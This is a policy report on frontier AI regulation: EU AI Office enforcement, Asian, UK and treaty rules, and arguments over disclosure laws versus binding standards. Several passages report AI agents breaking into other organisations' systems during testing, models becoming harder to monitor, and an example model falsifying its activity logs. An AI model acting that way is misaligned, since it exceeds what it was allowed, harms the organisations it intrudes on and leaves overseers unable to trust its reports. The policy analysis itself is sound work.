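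### Who signed and what refusal changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. According to Outlook Business (2025), xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

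A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all the duties in the Act, but it cannot use the Code to show that it has met them. It must instead convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. xAI is in this position only for transparency and copyright. Signatories also meet in a task force chaired by the AI Office to discuss how to apply the Code.

Refusing to sign the Code also brings closer scrutiny. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories "increased trust" and warns other companies to expect more requests for information and to answer them in more detail. By refusing, Meta avoids some specific commitments, such as the Code's rule on when to stop. The benefit may be small, because the Commission can ask why Meta's alternative is weaker than what its competitors accepted.

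### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office, which can take progressively stronger steps.

The AI Office can first demand documents and information (Article 91). If the answers are inadequate, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so (Article 92). The provider must give access to the model, which can include its source code. If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can tell the provider to comply, add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it (Article 93).

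A company can sometimes avoid an order by offering commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make those commitments legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition cases.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). For the company in the earlier example, with $2 billion in revenue, 3% would be $60 million, twenty times the combined maximum in the three US states for a first missing transparency report. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the figure at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model.

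In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers for cases where these fail. This is a sensible way to settle honest disagreements about methods. But because the dialogues are private, outsiders can't tell whether they were productive or officials gave way, which makes enforcement hard to judge.

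Limited staff may be another reason for this approach. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

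Even with more employees, the Office would start from what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several advocacy groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. The legal power to inspect a model already exists, but the Office needs enough people who can run the tests.

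### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

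The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. After these incidents, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his remarks from the news agency AFP.

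By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk reports that they asked how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

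On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any investigation would face the difficult legal question of whether the Act applies to a model under test, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives that view some support, since both companies signed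 it and it covers models both during development and after release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so the Commission would still have to show that the Act itself applies.

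## Rules in Asia and the United Kingdom, and international agreements

Outside the United States and the EU, South Korea has come closest to a disclosure law for frontier models. China requires companies to show the state more before they launch a chatbot, but its rules mostly concern the content the chatbot produces. Japan and the United Kingdom ask developers to cooperate but do not penalize those that refuse.

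### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three parts of the law: transparency duties for generative and "high-impact" AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a single system can fall under more than one part.

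Article 32 requires frontier developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry's draft safety notice, summarised in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT issues package of regulations*, generally set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the US state laws. It also added risk-based criteria, so a model could pass the compute threshold and still fall outside the duty. Article 32 doesn't require developers to publish anything. Users get notices and labels for realistic synthetic content, but these contain no information about how the developer tested the model.

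Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* gives the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act as 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, about a fiftieth of California's maximum. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for a fine that include violating a corrective order, refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a representative in the country. A developer that submitted no safety results would therefore normally be ordered to comply first, and fined only if it ignored the order. The requirement to appoint a representative matters because most frontier developers are foreign, and the act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market.

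The ministry has promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it will generally defer investigations as well as these fines, according to the US International Trade Administration. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That is a fair description of 2026, but the duties are already law, and the grace period could end as early as January 2027.

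The government has since amended the act, but the changes do not address frontier safety. The amendments that took effect on 21 July included priority for AI products in public purchasing and support for people at a disadvantage in using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Kim (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that in November critics were still complaining that the act leaves unclear who owes which duties.

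### China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the filing works like a licence, because the company can't properly launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing.

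The regulator learns a good deal about the product. Under the accompanying technical standard, the company checks the sources of its training data and tests the model on banks of questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, infringement of rights and unreliable answers. An American transparency report would instead concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The public sees only a list of the services that have completed the process, without the assessments.

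The measures refer to China's cybersecurity, data and other laws for penalties. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend the service, and companies probably fear suspension most.

The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not cover internal use, which the laws in California, New York and Illinois do cover. They probably also do not cover a company that only posts a model's weights for others to download. This second gap matters because Chinese developers release many of the leading open-weight models, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

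Newer Chinese measures come closer to addressing frontier safety but require little of developers. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. A government-backed framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is only guidance. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but don't create a separate reporting duty for frontier developers. China could add such a duty more easily than most countries because its regulator already examines models before launch.

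### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. It directs businesses to cooperate with government measures on AI. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then offer guidance and advice. The act has no compute threshold, no duty to file safety documents and no fines. A frontier developer that declined to answer the government's questions would not break any specific disclosure rule, although Japan's ordinary laws on privacy, copyright and crime would still apply.

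Japan's government instead relies on guidelines and on the Hiroshima Process, an international scheme it started when it chaired the G7 group of large economies in 2023. Its policy therefore depends more on voluntary reporting than that of any other country described here.

### The United Kingdom

The UK relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023. The institute isn't a regulator, and it tests frontier models with their developers' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

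Cooperation has nevertheless given the institute access to new models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with leading developers and the US government. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they build more powerful agents. But a company can end this access without being fined, and it has the most reason to do so when it expects bad results.

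Before the Labour Party won the 2024 election, it pledged in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, proposed a legal duty to share test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) noted that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 still had no AI bill.

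In October, British ministers announced that they would consider how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a bill on protecting essential services. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release systems they couldn't adequately control, but British law gave him no specific power to enforce that request.

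The government then tabled a new clause for the bill. Smith (2026) opposes the clause in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, and reads it as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and punish refusal. A developer could fall under these powers as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Even on this broad reading, the clause would protect essential services and would not require developers to publish anything. The Commons committee's November report still listed compulsory access to models, incident reporting and the power to halt a release among ten gaps in British rules.

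Smith's main worry is that Britain depends on foreign models and would get them late. The article cites GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Those figures are weak evidence against a British frontier law, because the UK had delays without one.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a similar argument to the BBC on 6 December. He called an AI law "not something any one country could pass" and said that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He is wrong that no single country could pass one, since South Korea has, and Australia is preparing a law with compulsory risk assessments and incident reports (Kim, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*). His point about bargaining power is better,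 because a company would give up far less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. This is a reason for Britain to copy duties that developers already meet elsewhere, or to seek a treaty.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding treaty on AI that directly addresses transparency. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Article 8 requires each party to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", including measures on identifying AI-generated content.

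The article leaves almost everything to each state. It does not define a frontier model, list required documents or set a deadline. A state could require developers to publish safety frameworks, but it could also argue that labels on synthetic images and oversight of AI in public services were adequate.

The convention is also less strict for companies than for public bodies. A state must apply the convention's main obligations to its own authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it can either apply those obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, records that the EU filed such a declaration when it ratified. The convention generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for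 use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy, so it may not cover much internal use. Its reporting duty applies to states, which must describe their own measures to a conference of the parties.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. It has 21 signatories, including every G7 member, but only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the required four further ratifications had arrived on 10 December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

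### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima Process has no legal force but asks companies for much more specific information. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD turned the code into a questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which asks participants about their policies and practices, including how they assess and manage risk, report incidents and share information.

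The first round produced 25 reports. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NTT, Salesforce and Fujitsu, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. Advisory firms and research and educational institutions also submitted reports, so participation extends beyond frontier developers. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* still counted 25 reporting organisations the following spring, on 4 May 2026. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 2 June and invited companies to update their answers every year, with a September deadline for inclusion in its next review.

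The OECD publishes the answers in full, but its staff check only that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that they will not verify the substance. The questionnaire also covers the organisation's general practices, while an American transparency report covers one model. A company could therefore describe an excellent testing programme in its annual answers without mentioning that its newest model had failed a test.

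### The Seoul commitments and later summits

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that South Korea and the UK hosted in May 2024. Others joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, but some missed that deadline.

The commitments were more demanding in one respect than the American laws that followed. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They would share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate".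 The companies decide when these exceptions apply, and no international body can require them to disclose what they withhold.

Later summits did not build on this. The Paris statement of February 2025 emphasised inclusive and sustainable AI, and the US and UK refused to sign it. At New Delhi in February 2026, companies made voluntary commitments to share anonymised data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments are useful, but they do not help governments learn whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

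### The United Nations

The UN's two AI bodies, both created by the General Assembly in 2025, have the widest membership but no authority over developers. According to the UN (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel brings together existing research for governments, but it can't require a company to hand over unpublished test results.

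The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the dialogue's mandate to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The dialogue's four themes are safety, economic opportunity, unequal access and human rights. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University.

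### What a treaty duty would need

A developer can ignore all of these international instruments without breaking international law, because the convention would bind only states and the Hiroshima and Seoul schemes are not binding. Information usually crosses borders because a national law required its publication or a company volunteered it.

A treaty that required disclosure would first need a shared definition of what to report. Existing rules differ on which models they cover and on whether a developer must report stolen model weights if no one has yet been hurt. Any threshold the states chose would soon need changing, so they would have to let a technical body update it without renegotiating the treaty.

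The treaty would also need a recipient for the reports. A nuclear convention adopted in 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster, offers a simple model. It requires a state to notify the countries that a nuclear accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. For AI, each country would need a law requiring developers to report to a national office, which would then pass the report on. Japan and the UK lack such a law. The OECD could probably handle the administration, but it doesn't check the reports it receives now, so it would need new staff and powers to judge whether a company had left something out.

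Secrecy is the hardest problem for an AI treaty, because a useful report on how a model evaded monitoring might help an attacker or a competitor do the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by classifying the information that states submit about private factories and letting them shield unrelated secrets during inspections. An AI treaty could likewise combine a public summary with a confidential report. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and each government would fear that the other could learn something valuable from the confidential report. An incident notice that omitted technical details would be easier to agree on than the full results of a model's safety tests.

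The Commons committee wants Britain to play a leading part in any such negotiation. It has asked for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. If the government believes that no country can legislate alone, it has a strong reason to seek a convention.

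## The case for starting with disclosure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science and technology office, disagreed about SB 1047. About two weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, they proposed an alternative in a joint TIME essay, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They argued that transparency has less potential downside than other kinds of regulation and a better chance of wide support.

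A year earlier, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly had similarly argued in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023) that AI regulation should begin with compulsory disclosure. Anthropic, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (a free-market think tank), and the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto have since made versions of the case. Their arguments differ in details but overlap enough to set out as one.

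### What only developers know

Lawmakers who regulate frontier AI on thin evidence may write useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for more evidence, they may be too late to prevent harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by Governor Newsom's expert group, takes this "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. It recommends policies that produce evidence, so that lawmakers can learn more without settling every question first.

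The companies hold much of that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for the effects of models after release.

The group also cites two historical examples. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public the companies paid to spread doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company called such forecasts speculative. The group says it isn't accusing AI companies of the same motives. The comparison is also imperfect because the tobacco companies knew cigarettes were harmful, whereas an AI developer may not know what its newest model can do until someone runs the right test. A disclosure rule can reveal only what the developer has found.

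Kokotajlo and Ball added a political argument that doesn't depend on any particular forecast of danger. AI companies say the public should decide AI policy democratically, but people can't do that if they don't know what the companies are building. A badly informed public might support harmful laws or fail to act when it should. Kokotajlo and Ball also feared that companies could build systems of world-changing capability almost entirely in secret, with only their own staff and perhaps a few senior officials aware of them. They considered that imbalance of power incompatible with republican government.

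Bommasani and colleagues say the information would also help officials buy AI services sensibly, judge whether companies' existing precautions are adequate, and direct limited enforcement staff to the worst cases. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass propose that developers also report safety-critical information to others in the industry, so that companies can manage their own risks better.

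### From promise to legal duty

The largest developers were already writing most of these documents before SB 53, so a duty to publish them should cost little. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) argues that a law would still add something, because companies could no longer withdraw their disclosures as their models became more powerful. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, warns that without a law, competition could give companies growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. For example, a company that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic has an interest here, because a law would make its competitors bear a cost that it already pays. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and a common rule is the usual remedy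 when competition puts careful firms at a disadvantage.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* shows how a law would make voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer would have to write and publish a safety framework, follow it, and name a senior officer responsible for it. Before releasing a model, the company would have to confirm that it had put the framework into practice. The law would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and an attorney general could seek penalties for material violations. The company would have 30 days to correct a problem. SB 53 has no such grace period, although trade groups asked for one of at least 60 days.

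Suppose a company promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, and an employee learns that it skipped the test. Without a disclosure law, the company may have broken only its own policy. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so the employee might have no protection. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would be illegal for the company to falsely claim that it had run the test, so the employee would be protected in reporting such a claim and the attorney general could bring a case.

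The strongest part of the argument for starting with disclosure is that legislators can hold companies to their own statements without knowing which tests are best.

### Whether the rules can change with the technology

Anthropic argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Bailey agrees in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If California had written the best biological-weapons test of 2025 into SB 53, companies might now be running a test that no longer suits their models. If a law instead requires companies to describe their current tests, legislators don't need to amend it every time the tests improve.

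The contents of the disclosed documents can be kept current this way, but other parts of a disclosure law still become outdated. The compute threshold may stop covering the right models, and the definition of a critical safety incident may miss new kinds of failure. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers by January 2027 and each year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) counts this among the law's weaknesses.

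Supporters also say that governments can start with disclosure and still pass stricter laws later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for governments preparing for very powerful AI, recommends reporting rules partly because they would give officials practice in collecting and analysing sensitive information. Without such practice, an agency would struggle to judge a safety assessment in an emergency.

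There is some evidence that disclosure requirements can lead to stronger rules. Illinois added independent audits less than a year after Newsom signed California's SB 53, and OpenAI called in 2026 for California to strengthen its law. But New York moved in the opposite direction. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final act, which uses California's approach, has no such ban.

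The expert group's own account of tobacco regulation also counts against this part of the case. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and weak federal regulation then overrode tougher state efforts. A modest disclosure rule can therefore take the place of stricter law, especially if Congress uses it to override state laws.

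### Where supporters disagree

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state, foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026. It finds an imperfect consensus, with governments still divided over definitions and scope. Advocates of disclosure have similar disagreements.

Proposals differ on how much the public should see. Kokotajlo and Ball wanted companies to announce a major new capability when they first observed it, even in a model still in development. The federal AI Safety Institute could announce it without naming the company. They also wanted companies to publish redacted "safety cases", which explain why a model won't cause a catastrophe, including for internal models. Anthropic's proposal centres on the safety framework and a system card at release, and has no separate reporting duty for internal models.

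Bommasani and colleagues generally favour public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. They accept that some information should go only to a government agency or a qualified auditor. In California, the July 2025 version of SB 53, as the Assembly committee described it, would have required companies to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. By September, the bill instead had them send summaries to the state in confidence.

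Kokotajlo and Ball's concern about unreleased models looks better founded after 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. A report published only at release comes too late to warn anyone about such incidents.

Supporters also differ on who should write the rules for the documents. Anthropic wants flexible requirements that let each company develop its own methods. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish. The Assembly committee noted that when this is left to companies, model cards vary so much in detail that readers may wrongly conclude that one model is safer than another. A standard set of tests would make comparison easier, but it would bring back the problem of outdated rules. A better compromise is to standardise the questions and the format, and let companies choose and defend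 their tests.

Another dispute is over which companies to cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Anthropic suggested thresholds of around $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Bommasani and colleagues warned against ordinary company-size thresholds because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, as DeepSeek showed. Size is still a reasonable test of which companies can afford to meet disclosure requirements.

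Most of these supporters see disclosure as only a first step. Anthropic calls its plan an interim measure, Bailey calls compulsory transparency a starting point, and Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency often needs independent verification to produce accountability. Kokotajlo and Ball gave disclosure the largest role, calling transparency "the key to making AI go well" and saying that safety cases would not need a regulator's approval. The state laws require far less than the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which was written for a proposed deal between the United States and China and considers who should have real-time access to data centres and who should know about experiments in progress.

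### Vague documents

A company could satisfy a disclosure law with pages of general assurances, and existing rules on training data give some reason to expect this. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems stay hidden. The same could happen with safety frameworks. A reader who learns that a company "conducts rigorous biological evaluations" still doesn't know what result would make it delay a release.

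Supporters reply that critics can compare even an incomplete document with the company's conduct and with its competitors' documents. Anthropic expects this to help people distinguish responsible developers from irresponsible ones. Some critics already do such work. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses companies' safety efforts, noted that Anthropic's chief executive predicted artificial general intelligence by 2026, but that the company had no plan for reaching the level of security it would require by then.

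This reply holds only if the documents contain enough detail to expose a weak policy, and if customers, officials or journalists act on what they find. A ban on false statements doesn't help much, because a vague statement is hard to prove false.

### Secrets and security

Publication might also help attackers and rivals. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups feared that criminals or foreign adversaries could steal the confidential internal-use summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. They also wanted companies to be free to leave out sensitive information without justifying each redaction.

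Supporters respond that a company can disclose a risk without revealing how to exploit it. Kokotajlo and Ball would have a company disclose that its model had reached a capability, but not how it did so. Anthropic would let companies redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, as long as they briefly identified and justified the redactions.

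The trade groups cited Bommasani and colleagues as a warning against the level of disclosure in SB 53, but the passage they quoted gives them little support. Bommasani and colleagues write that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, and they advise care with specific vulnerabilities and advance notice to those who can fix them. SB 53 is broadly consistent with that advice, since it allows redactions in public documents and keeps the internal-use summaries confidential.

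This reply depends mostly on careful drafting, although the state must also show that it can protect the files. But every redaction makes it harder for the public to check the company, and a company might remove the one test result that readers most need. Even if an announcement is anonymous, rivals could often guess which company made the breakthrough because there are so few frontier developers, and just learning that it was possible might encourage them to try.

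### Lowered standards

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can weaken its own framework and still obey the law, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's original bill because it would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards, which would have given the public recourse against a company whose policy was inadequate.

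The best reply is that the law makes the retreat visible. A company that drops a safeguard must justify the change in writing, so customers, employees and legislators can object. Without the law, it could drop the safeguard and tell no one. But Anthropic overstates this benefit in its letter when it suggests that SB 53 would stop competition from eroding safety programmes. The law prevents a company from quietly abandoning its disclosures, but the company can still drop the safeguards they describe if it does so openly. If every leading developer does this, customers can't switch to a more careful one.

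Disclosure rules in other industries provide some evidence of whether publicity would restrain companies. If publicity doesn't restrain them, legislators will at least know that standards are falling. They would then have to pass stricter rules before the weaker safeguards led to serious harm, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that the opportunity to set up effective governance may not last.

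## The case for binding standards, audits and government approval

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals argued in a letter to US Senate leaders that disclosure would keep falling short unless Congress added binding standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published the letter. The signatories include groups that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and groups with different concerns, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Daniel Kokotajlo also signed, two years after making the case for transparency with Dean Ball.

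At the time, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The signatories wanted the government, rather than companies, to set mandatory safety standards. They also wanted independent audits of advanced models and of how companies develop them, and a federal law that states could add to.

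### What disclosure leaves undone

The signatories' first complaint is that a company that writes its own safety framework is setting its own rules. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made the same point in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." California makes a large developer keep the promises in its framework but doesn't require those promises to be good ones.

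They also argue that outsiders can't check what companies publish. The letter's claim that lawmakers and the public have no meaningful insight into what the models can do goes too far, since anyone can read the leading developers' transparency reports. But the developers write those reports and can omit events that no law requires them to disclose. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew of the incident for weeks before it became public in September. California's definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that the company may have had no duty to report it. Legislators could fix that by widening the definition, so this example supports better disclosure at least as much as it supports a regulator.

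The third complaint is harder to answer with more disclosure. In the earlier example, the company whose model falsified its activity logs would report the discovery to officials in three states, but none of the three laws lets those officials order the company to stop using or selling the model. If the company reported on time and followed its own framework, it would not owe a fine either. The European Commission, by contrast, can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

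### Remedies, from audits to liability

An independent audit is the mildest remedy. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check whether a company has followed its own framework. An auditor could also judge whether the safeguards are adequate, but would need a standard that the company hadn't written. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, favours closer supervision. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas and said that a law should require them everywhere. A monitor may learn of an incident on the day it happens, while a yearly auditor may find it in the records months later. Neither can do much about it unless someone has the authority to act on the finding.

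Government testing goes further because officials run the tests themselves. Its main advantage is access to secrets. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how to build one, and private auditors mostly don't. The obvious choice for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

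With binding standards, the government also decides what result is good enough. A standard can be specific, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to extract help with a pathogen. It can also be general, like the duty of care in the Senate draft, which would leave courts to decide afterwards whether a company had been careless. Specific standards are easier to follow but go out of date faster.

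Under a licensing law, a model stays off the market until officials approve it, whereas if the government only has the power to block a release, the model goes on sale unless officials act in time. Licensing once had support within the industry. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models while the EU was rewriting its draft AI Act to cover generative AI.

Limits on the growth of capabilities would apply earlier still, while a company develops its models. Supporters worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. If that process became fast enough, a company could have a dangerous model before anyone had finished testing the previous one, and a check at release would come too late.

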